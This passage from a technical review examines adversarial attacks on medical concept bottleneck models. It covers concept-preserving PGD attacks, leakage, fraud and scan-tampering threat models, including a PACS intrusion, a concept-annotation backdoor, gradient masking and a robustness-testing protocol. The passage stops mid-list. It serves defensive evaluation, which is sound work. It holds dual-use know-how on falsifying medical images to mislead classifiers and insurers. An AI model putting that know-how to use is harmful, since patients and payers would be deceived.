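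The bird annotations partly explain this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, including birds whose legs or bill are out of view. A model can therefore do well by recognising the species and assigning that species' concepts. The knee findings were recorded for each X-ray separately, which removes this particular shortcut.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of annotations using pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, typically 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for a concept fell on the correct card. When certain cards always appeared together, the model usually failed to separate them. The team then made versions of the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset in which the same findings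 always occurred together, and the model used much the same pixels for all of those findings.

If a knee model's training images never show bone spurs without a narrowed joint space, nothing in its training distinguishes the two. A perturbation that made both concept scores wrong would still leave them looking consistent.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned the question into an attack. For each concept $j$, they fix the pixels in the region $R_j$ that determines the concept, let an attacker change everything else, and measure how far the score moves:

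$$\max_{x'} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big| \quad \text{such that} \quad x'_a = x_a \ \text{for every pixel } a \in R_j(x)$$

The test measures how much a concept's score changes when pixels outside that concept's region change, averaged over the concepts. The result is zero if each score depends only on its own region. Many of the models tested failed, even on simple data with no misleading correlations to learn. The main version puts no limit on how much the other pixels may change, so it can produce very unnatural images, but a version with a limit gave similar results up to a point. There are also two gentler tests. One masks the region of another concept, and the other compares real images in which the concept has the same value.

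The attack version would suit knee X-rays well, since an anatomist could mark the region for each finding. But it would miss changes an attacker makes to pixels inside that region.

### Changing the label while the concepts stay the same

Sinha and colleagues' erasure attacks make the concept predictions wrong without changing the predicted label. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024), an attack instead counts as successful if the label changes while every concept score stays on the same side of its 0.5 cut-off, so a reader who sees only "present" or "absent" for each concept notices no change in the findings.

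The attack modifies PGD. In each round it does the following:

1. It stops with a failure if any concept has crossed its cut-off, and with a success if the label has changed.
2. It works out the usual PGD step against the label.
3. It looks for concepts that are close to their cut-offs.
4. For each of these, it finds the pixels whose planned change would push the concept towards the cut-off. It cancels those changes or partly reverses them.
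5. It applies the remaining changes and keeps the image within the allowed range.

Opsahl and Antun tested an ordinary CBM with soft scores on bird pictures and on artificial pictures of two shapes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on images the model had classified correctly, and how often plain PGD met the same condition by accident.

| Data | Concept-preserving attack | Plain PGD |
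|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Shapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Shapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

On the shapes, plain PGD did almost as well, although it does nothing to keep the concepts unchanged. Evidently, the model's label was easy to change without moving any concept across its cut-off. With 112 bird concepts, plain PGD is much more likely to flip at least one, so the extra steps that preserve the concepts matter more.

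The bird result has a serious weakness because the model had barely learned its concepts. It got 15 or more concepts wrong on about half of the images, roughly what guessing would give. In the shapes experiment the model did learn its concepts, so the lower figures there are better evidence. However, those concepts describe size, colour and stripes, while the class is the pair of shapes. Passing information about the shapes through the scores would therefore help the model predict the class, and it might help less in a medical model whose findings define the diagnosis.

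Opsahl and Antun set the perturbation budget to 1, which is practically no limit. But for the bird images, they took 300 steps of 0.000075, which can change a pixel by at most 0.0225, or about 6 grey levels out of 255. For the shapes, they took 800 steps of 0.001, which allow almost any change. They did not test medical images, so the success rate on X-rays or skin lesions is unknown.

### When the attack cannot work

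The attack needs some way for the label to change while the displayed concepts stay fixed. If the label predictor receives only rounded concepts, there is none. Let $b(x)$ be the list of rounded concepts and $F$ a fixed rule that computes the label from it. For an original image $x$ and an attacked image $x'$:

$$b(x') = b(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad F(b(x')) = F(b(x))$$

If the label predictor receives exactly the levels shown on the screen, an attacker can change the diagnosis only by changing at least one displayed finding, which a clinician can check against the image. This holds for perturbations of any size and for any label rule, including when findings have more than two levels, such as mild, moderate and severe narrowing.

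The guarantee does not cover every model that researchers call "hard". The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues samples many sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting labels. Suppose it labels a lesion a melanoma only if three signs are all present, and each sign has a probability of 0.9. The model then gives melanoma a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. If an attacker lowers each sign's probability to 0.7, the probability of melanoma falls to 34% and the model predicts a harmless mole, although each sign is still more likely present than absent.

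The guarantee also fails if the model has a path around the bottleneck. Opsahl and Antun propose hybrid models with a connection that carries other image features straight to the label predictor. When they rounded the concept scores on bird images, the ordinary CBM lost a lot of accuracy and the hybrids lost little, which suggests that the hybrids got much of their information from elsewhere. An attacker could target that connection and leave the concept scores unchanged, but Opsahl and Antun did not attack the hybrids.

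Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that such extra information is often worth having, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed features was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for one without them, and it predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded well to corrections, because training penalized errors it made after the true concepts had been filled in. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and leaves each concept's own information where a correction can change it.

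That is a strong argument about accuracy and correction, but it does not cover attacks, and Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the concern that leakage encourages shortcuts. The 500 unnamed features are useful because they can change the label when the concepts do not, which also makes them useful to an attacker. The case for them is weaker for knees, where the ten true findings predict the grade with an error of only 0.16, so better detection of those findings would help more than extra information.

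### Correcting a model with its own answers

Real datasets rarely allow a clean test of leakage, because nobody knows exactly how the concepts determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built two synthetic benchmarks with known rules. In one, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts, and the researchers measure whether an expert who corrects the concepts gets better results than an ordinary network alone. In the other, a model checks whether Sudoku boards are valid, and they measure how much of the checking it saves a person.

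With the concepts from the true rule, the robot CBM had an accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 88% for the ordinary network. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy to 92.0%. When the annotators' concepts left out some foot shapes, accuracy reached only 85.7% after all corrections. With concepts labelled by CLIP, corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

To find out why, the team "corrected" each model with its own answers, replacing a concept score of 0.8, for example, with "present". No concept switched between present and absent, so a model that used only those two values should have been unaffected. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concept scores they replaced.

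| Source of the concepts | Own answers entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

For the automated concepts, most or all of the damage came from replacing the score, regardless of the new value. These models used information in the exact scores that a display of "present" or "absent" would hide. The concept-preserving attack exploits the same dependence, so the own-answers test could serve as a quick warning sign. However, Skirzyński and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and nobody has yet shown that a larger drop in this test predicts an easier attack.

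The pattern was similar on real images of skin lesions. On Derm7pt, the performance of a CBM with clinicians' concepts rose from 69.0% to 83.8% when its concepts were corrected. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8% after all of them. A dermatologist who corrected one or two of the label-free model's findings would, on average, have made its diagnosis worse.

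A prediction that depends on many concepts is vulnerable to an error in any one of them. In the Sudoku benchmark, a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. Lowering the image resolution reduced the accuracy of individual concepts from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. At a required accuracy of 99%, the share of boards the CBM could handle without help fell from 80% to 59%. Low resolution is not an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence, because flipping one finding is enough to rule out a diagnosis that requires every finding on a list.

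### Why more leakage does not always mean less robustness

The standard leakage measure compares how much information the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ contain about the label $y$. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for CBMs, uses this version:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\{I(y;\hat{c}_i) - I(y;c_i),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $I$ is the information that two quantities share, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the skin-lesion example, the true concepts contain no information about the diagnosis and each score reveals it completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.55 instead of 0.93 and 0.90, the leakage would still be 1, but the attacker would have to move each score by 0.22 instead of 0.015, about 15 times as far. Leakage measures how much a score reveals, not robustness, which depends on how far the score must move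 and how easily changes to the pixels move it.

A low leakage value can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four kinds of concept model trained on the robots. The ordinary CBM scored 0.052 and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because, until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't filter the image information used to predict the label.

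An attacker doesn't need leakage to change the label while leaving the findings unchanged. In the earlier melanoma example based on Sridhar's formula, soft scores and a label close to its boundary were enough to change the diagnosis to benign with all three signs still marked as present. That example did not rely on the scores carrying extra information.

The attack experiments only loosely fit the idea that leakage increases vulnerability. Joint models leak more than sequential ones, and Sinha and colleagues usually found the joint models easier to attack, except when one perturbation shifted all ten knee findings. None of these experiments measured leakage and attack success in the same models, so they cannot separate the effect of leakage from other effects of the training method.

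Rounding each finding's score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor is the only measure here that rules out a hidden change of diagnosis in a medical model. Rounding loses some accuracy, and an attacker can still easily flip a finding with a score of 0.51.

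## Which perturbations could affect real medical images

Most of the attacks described so far require the ability to change an image pixel by pixel, and many also require access to the model's gradients. How much a clinic should worry about results from PGD and similar tests depends partly on whether anyone around a hospital has such access and a reason to use it.

### Who could alter an image, and why

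The best-known motive is billing fraud. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist might start by submitting pictures of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks that each picture shows the right patient, the dermatologist can add invisible noise to the real picture instead. In the team's demonstration, a classifier rated a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after they added such noise. Borderline moles would be the safest choice because experts already disagree about them.

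This scenario weakens the argument that named concepts expose tampering. The doctor who would normally compare the concepts with the image is the attacker, so an auditor at the insurance company has to make the comparison instead. The attacker would also want the concepts to support the false diagnosis, which is harder than changing the diagnosis alone.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, suggest that an insurer could add noise to mildly abnormal retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery, and that a drug company could alter the scans that measure tumours in a trial. Both examples assume that algorithms will decide on payments and drug approvals. *CT-GAN* (2019) used an image generator to add or remove signs of disease in CT scans. According to The Week's *Researchers hack CT scans to create fake cancers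 in imaging* (2019), the researchers suggested that attackers might do this to commit terrorism or murder, or to stop a political candidate.

An attacker's options depend on where they can access the image. A doctor can tamper with an image while taking it, by choosing the camera angle or sticking a patterned patch on the lens. Scanners may also be vulnerable because, as the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) points out, they are usually connected to the hospital network.

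After capture, the image travels to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). *Medical Device Image* (2019), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), lists the workstations where technicians capture scans and the archive server among the points of attack. During a covert security test, the *CT-GAN* team intercepted and altered scans in a working hospital's network. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses*, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, blamed hospitals for not digitally signing scans or encrypting their PACS networks.

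A patient can defraud an insurer without breaking into a hospital's network. In JD Supra's *Addressing Deep Fake Scans Is Critical*, Mirsky notes that patients can get copies of their own scans, alter them at home and submit them, which is much simpler than infecting the network.

Finlayson and colleagues (2018) tested such attacks on three ordinary classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They used PGD with a budget of 0.02, which is about 5 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1. They also tried patches, which are plainly visible but work on any image, so the attacker doesn't need to see the image in advance. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images of the disease or of healthy tissue. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

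| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The black-box results matter most for fraud, since a dermatologist is unlikely to have the insurer's model. They somewhat overstate the attacker's chances, because the team built the perturbations on a substitute model with the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues also note that nearly all of the most successful medical image classifiers start from one of a few pretrained networks, which could make transferable attacks easier to build. The patches are a less convincing threat, because the team pasted them into image files instead of photographing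 anything through a real lens, and anyone who looked at the picture would notice them.

### Easier ways to cheat

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an attack of this kind in health care, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case since. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack might never be discovered. But the crimes that have been discovered suggest that criminals have easier options.

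People already use AI for health fraud without altering any images. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, describes June 2025 cases in which US prosecutors charged 324 people over schemes with more than $14.6 billion in intended losses. The prosecutors accused two marketing executives of using AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products, to support about $703 million in false claims. A language model can also write the records for a procedure that never took place, which is much less work than fooling an image classifier.

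Criminals who break into health systems can make money without altering the scans. Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reports on a 2024 ransomware attack on a British laboratory company, in which the attackers stole patient data from several health service bodies. An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient might be able to change the written report or insert a convincing tumour, as in *CT-GAN*. Neither attack requires knowledge of the hospital's classifier. Rafferty and colleagues also consider it very unlikely that an attacker would know the internals of a medical model.

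Invisible noise is therefore mainly useful to someone who controls the image but not the model's output, and who expects another person to check the image. A dishonest doctor, a trial sponsor or a patient fits this description better than a hacker does. According to Finlayson and colleagues, such people might eventually need to add noise to an image rather than swap it, because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer can therefore detect a swapped image automatically, whereas a perturbed image still shows the right patient. The threat would grow if insurers relied more on image classifiers and checked identities more strictly.

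Worst-case tests can reveal what a model relies on, even if nobody attacks a clinic this way. If changes that no radiologist would notice can switch a bone-spur score from absent to present, the score depends on something other than bone spurs. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for ordinary classifiers. It applies even more to CBMs, because their main attraction is that each score measures the concept it is named after.

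Finlayson and colleagues stress that the noise in an adversarial image has almost no chance of arising by accident, so a model that fails every PGD test may still be accurate on untouched images. A PGD failure is good evidence that the concept scores depend on more than the named findings, but poor evidence of how many patients will be misdiagnosed.

### When the model's answer should change

Pal and colleagues and Rafferty and colleagues both use image generators to produce changes that look more natural than pixel noise. Such changes can alter the disease in the picture, and then a different answer from the model may be correct. The right behaviour for a CBM depends on what happened to the visible findings:

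| Change to the image | Concept scores should | Diagnosis should |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, no visible finding altered | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| One sign of a disease replaced by another sign of it | Change | Stay the same |
| Signs of another disease added | Change | Include the new disease |
| All signs of the disease removed | Change | Change |

With an ordinary classifier, a tester can check only the diagnosis (the last column). With a CBM, the tester can also check the concept predictions (the middle column), which can change too much or too little. In Sinha and colleagues' erasure attack, the model no longer predicts a bone spur that is still visible on the film, which is an error. If someone edits the film to remove the spur, the same prediction is correct.

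*CT-GAN* belongs in the last two rows. If a CBM detects a fabricated nodule in a scan, its output is correct for that image, and a radiologist who checks the concept against the image will probably see the nodule too. Neither a more robust model nor a readable concept list can fix that. The hospital would have to detect that the scan had changed since the machine produced it, for instance by comparing its digital fingerprint with one stored at capture.

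### CoRPA: rewriting the report and drawing a new X-ray

Rafferty and colleagues designed CoRPA, short for Concept-based Report Perturbation Attack, because pixel attacks take no account of clinical findings. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in six classes: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The method has four steps:

1. Software searches the radiology report for 17 concepts, such as a nodule or an enlarged heart, much as it did for the team's lung cancer model. This gives a list of 17 zeros and ones.
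2. The software makes four altered copies of the list. Two change the signs of the patient's own disease, and two add signs of another disease chosen at random. The healthy and enlarged-heart classes have only one concept each, so all four of their copies add another disease.
3. The software rewrites the report to match each list. It deletes sentences about removed concepts and inserts a sentence about the new one, taken from the reports in the test set.
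4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the team fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, draws an X-ray from the rewritten text.

The 3,590 test X-rays yielded 14,360 new images. The average failure rates mentioned earlier for seven ordinary classifiers come from these images. They were 47% for changes within a disease and 88% when a second disease was added.

The 88% says little about robustness. To pass, a classifier has to put the right two classes on top, and six classes form 15 possible pairs, so a classifier that ranked them at random would fail this often:

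$$1 - \frac{1}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{14}{15} \approx 93\%$$

The seven classifiers therefore did only slightly better than guessing, but the test sometimes requires a contradictory answer. Based on the class sizes in the paper, 56% of the images with an added disease started from a healthy X-ray. To pass on these images, a classifier has to rank both "healthy" and the new disease in its top two. A chest with pneumonia is not healthy, and the team's own labelling rule removes "healthy" whenever a report mentions any disease. A classifier that ranked pneumonia first and fluid around the lung second would fail, even though it had found the pneumonia.

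The 47% failure rate for changes within a disease is less meaningful than it looks. The classifier only has to keep the original label, and 53% of these images come from X-rays labelled as fluid around the lung, so a classifier that always gave this answer would also fail on 47%. DenseNet161, which had the best average precision on real X-rays, failed on 54% of the images, while ConvNeXt-B, which had the worst, failed on 42%. This difference would be surprising if the test measured how well a classifier recognises different signs of the same disease.

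A likely explanation is that the classifiers barely worked on the generated images. Their average AUC was between 0.65 and 0.85 on real X-rays but between 0.52 and 0.55, close to chance, on the generated ones. The generator receives only text, not the patient's X-ray, so it produces an image of a different chest. It may leave out the intended finding, and its images may differ from real X-rays in ways that make a classifier less accurate. The team did not test images generated from unaltered reports, which they needed to separate these effects from those of the changed concepts. No clinician checked whether the generated images showed the intended findings.

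Rafferty and colleagues present CoRPA's altered concepts as the kind of mistakes radiologists make, such as missing a finding or reporting the wrong disease. But a radiologist's mistake changes the report, not the X-ray. CoRPA generates a new X-ray that matches the mistaken report, so a classifier that follows the new findings is classifying the image correctly.

The team also found that some of the classifiers that best resisted pixel attacks did worst on CoRPA, and concluded that pixel tests miss clinically relevant weaknesses. That may be true, but overall failure rates ranged only from 76% to 82%, and the differences are hard to interpret without the control. The idea would suit CBMs better than the classifiers in the experiment, because the altered list contains the concepts the model should report. It is also quick to set up, as the radiologist needed less than an hour to identify the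 concepts.

### Text-guided diffusion attacks

In August 2026, Pal and colleagues published an attack that starts from the patient's own X-ray. It also uses Stable Diffusion, which compresses an image into a latent code $z_0$, adds random noise $n$, and then estimates the noise in order to remove it. The setting $\alpha_t$ determines how much of the original code remains:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; n, \qquad \hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat{n}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

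If the estimate $\hat{n}$ were perfect, the generator would recover the original code. Subtracting one code from the other shows what happens when it is not:

$$\hat{z}_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;(n - \hat{n})$$

The change to the code is the generator's error in estimating the noise, multiplied by a constant. The estimate also depends on a text prompt, here "chest X-ray image of … pathology" with an artificial word in the gap. The attack adjusts how the text encoder represents this prompt until the generator's errors produce an X-ray that the classifier misclassifies. The generator and classifier stay fixed. Unlike CoRPA, the method needs no radiology report, but it needs gradients through the classifier, so it is a white-box attack like PGD.

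Pal and colleagues attacked three ordinary classifiers, first on atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) alone and then on 15 labels at once. The table shows the AUC.

| Task | Classifier | No attack | PGD | Text-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
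| 15 labels | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 labels | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 labels | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row, but the PGD results look too weak for a fair comparison. White-box PGD barely affected two of the undefended atelectasis classifiers, and the paper doesn't give its perturbation budget or number of steps. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, white-box PGD reduced the AUC to zero on all three kinds of image. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attacks through a generator are stronger than pixel attacks.

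The figures for the new attack are also hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues write that they evaluated only successful attacks. In the atelectasis task, a successfully attacked image scores at most 0.5 if it is diseased and above 0.5 if it is healthy. Every healthy image would then outrank every diseased one, and the AUC would be zero. The reported values of 0.39 to 0.56 must include something else, perhaps failed attacks, but Pal and colleagues report no success rate.

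The more valuable part of the study is a clinical check, which CoRPA lacks. A clinician, apparently only one, compared the attacked images with the originals and found that the clinical reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the images with 15 labels. The classifiers' new answers for the atelectasis images were therefore mostly real errors. For about a quarter of the others, the attack may have changed the visible disease, so the classifier's new answer could be partly right.

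Pal and colleagues don't say how many images the clinician read. They also don't include a control in which the generator reconstructs an X-ray without an attack. The generator's noise estimate is never perfect, so even an ordinary reconstruction changes the image a little and might affect both the classifier and the clinician.

Plain pixel noise has an advantage over both kinds of generated image for testing a CBM. If the noise is small enough, the visible findings don't change, so any large change in a concept score is an error. Generated images may better reflect the variety of real X-rays, but a clinician has to confirm what each one shows before anyone can count the model's errors. Pal and colleagues' attack could target a single concept score instead of the diagnosis, but they didn't try it on a CBM.

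### Poisoned concept annotations

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a backdoor attack called CAT, in which the attacker changes the concept annotations of some training images and gives these images a chosen label. The trigger is a particular combination of concept values, not a patch in the image. On bird photographs, a stronger version, CAT+, used 20 of 116 concepts as the trigger. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the trigger produced the chosen label 87.5% of the time, while accuracy on clean data fell only from 80.7% to 78.8%. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. A medical version of the attack is conceivable wherever outsiders or software supply the annotations, but Lai and colleagues tested no medical images, and a 20-concept trigger would not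 fit into a knee model with ten findings. They also wrote the trigger directly into the predicted concept scores. As they acknowledge, a real attacker would need an image that makes the model predict all of those values. Sridhar's attack on concept scores faces the same obstacle.

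## How to test a medical concept model against attack

An attack can fail because the model resists every perturbation within the budget, or because the attack missed one that would have worked. Much of the evidence that CBMs resist attack comes from PGD, sometimes with only a few steps, which leaves both explanations possible.

The record of ordinary classifiers is a reason to be suspicious of robustness claims. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradients less useful to the attacker. Better attacks, within the original perturbation budgets, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely mainly on disrupting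 gradients.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient that PGD follows is zero, random or misleading. The search then goes nowhere, even when a damaging perturbation is close by. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds, and a CBM can have any of them:

- Some operations have no useful slope. Rounding a concept score is one, and a decision tree that turns concepts into a diagnosis is another.
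- Randomness makes the gradient change from run to run. The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues, which samples yes-or-no concepts, has this property.
- The gradient can shrink to nothing on its way through the network. Saturated concept scores, which lie extremely close to 0 or 1, have this effect.

For a yes-or-no finding, the score is usually a sigmoid function of the evidence, $s = \sigma(z)$, and its slope is:

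$$\frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s)$$

The slope is 0.25 at $z = 0$, where the score is 0.5, about 0.1 at $z = 2$ and about 0.00005 at $z = 10$. At $z = 20$ it is about two billionths, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to 1 and the slope to 0. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny slope doesn't weaken the attack by itself, but when the slope is exactly 0, the gradient has no sign and PGD stops changing the pixels.

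Attacking the concept loss instead of the score doesn't help. For a finding that is present, the usual loss is $-\ln s$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $s - 1$, which also rounds to zero when $s$ is very close to 1. If the attack sums the losses of several findings, problems start even before the slope rounds to zero, because the findings closest to their cut-offs dominate the gradient and the saturated ones contribute very little.

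None of this makes a finding harder to falsify. Suppose a developer multiplies every $z$ by 20. Each finding stays on the same side of its cut-off in every possible image, so the same perturbations falsify it, but PGD may no longer find them. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a classifier of small photographs. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the model's raw class scores by a constant changed none of its predictions but gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

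An attack on a CBM's concepts can avoid gradient masking by targeting $z$ directly. An attack on the label needs more care because its gradient has to pass through the sigmoid. If Rasheed and colleagues' sequential CBM gave its label predictor saturated scores, masking could explain part of its 10.7-point lead on birds. Masking is less of a concern for a model that predicts knee findings on a continuous scale, because it doesn't need a sigmoid.

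### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on how carefully a researcher tuned the attack. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is the self-adjusting version of PGD that Zhang and colleagues used. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, and then continues from the best point so far.
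- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, which stays the same when someone multiplies all the class scores by a constant.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking does not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Even so, they call it a minimal test. AutoAttack is now commonly used to compare models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used it to rank more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

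AutoAttack does not fit medical CBMs without changes. The DLR loss compares the score of the true class $z_y$ with the best score among the other classes, and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

A model that classifies images as melanoma or benign has no third score, and neither does a single yes-or-no concept. The knee model outputs one continuous number, so it has no class scores. AutoAttack also targets only the label, so a model could pass it even if an attacker can still falsify every finding.

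### Attacks designed for one model

An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on 13 published defences, almost all of which their own developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks were simpler than the developers' attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and the paper concludes that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

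If a CBM rounds its concepts, the tester can compute the prediction with the real rounding but calculate the gradient as if the scores had passed through unchanged. If the CBM samples its concepts, the tester can average the gradient over many samples. Athalye and colleagues introduced the first technique and used both.

A decision tree is even easier to bypass. The lung cancer model of Rafferty and colleagues has six concepts. If its tree considers only whether each concept is present, there are 64 possible combinations, and an attacker can look up which of them the tree classifies as "healthy". The attacker then only has to push the concept scores towards the nearest of those combinations, which doesn't require a gradient through the tree.

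Tramèr and colleagues also found that many tests used a loss that was a poor stand-in for success, so that an attack could maximise the loss and still fail. The weighted sum of label and concept terms in Sinha and colleagues' attack has this weakness, because it can rise when the model becomes even surer of the label while the findings barely move. It would be better to penalise the label term only when the label is in danger. To remove finding $j$, for example, the attacker could maximise:

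$$-z_j(x+\delta)\; -\; \lambda\,\max\{0,\ \kappa - m(x+\delta)\}$$

Here $m$ is the original label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, $\kappa$ is a small safety margin and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. When the lead exceeds $\kappa$, the penalty is zero and the attack's objective depends only on the finding.

Sinha and colleagues' attack also stops as soon as the label changes, even if a small step back would have restored the label and let the search continue. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues avoid this in a similar attack on heatmaps for three sets of medical images. Their search continues through points where the label is wrong and records the best point so far where the label is right.

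### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random search finds damaging perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
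- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The second sign is telling because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If the black-box attack does better, the gradients must be misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking this image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack succeeds. The third sign matters because an attacker with an unlimited budget can change the X-ray in any way, including replacing it with another patient's.

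Two proposed defences for CBMs have produced suspicious figures. In Sinha and colleagues' defended knee model, the success rate of erasure attacks stayed at 1% when the attack budget doubled. Sridhar reports that changing a defended bird model's label requires an average concept shift of more than 4,200. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, so no image could produce such a shift, and the figure is of little use for judging real attacks.

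A model without any of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist as proof that gradients are not masked, particularly for defences that add random noise. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack itself. The test modifies the classification task so that a damaging perturbation is certain to exist, then runs the attack. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure against the original model is not evidence of robustness. A tester could apply this test to a single finding in a CBM.

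These checks are needed even when a model's explanations look sensible. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence whose gradients look meaningful to people and found very little robustness. A heatmap that outlines a bone spur is therefore weak evidence that the bone-spur score will withstand an attack.

### A test protocol

Most of the following steps adapt the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following it mechanically.

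1. **Fix the threat model.** State what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a clinic might want an insurer's model to report melanoma, know how the model works, and be able to change each pixel of the stored file by up to two grey levels. Assume that the attacker knows about any defence. Without a stated threat model, no experiment could refute a claim of robustness.
2. **Attack the whole pipeline.** Start from the stored file and include every step up to the displayed findings and diagnosis, including resizing and rounding.
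3. **Run four separate attacks.** The table below lists their goals.
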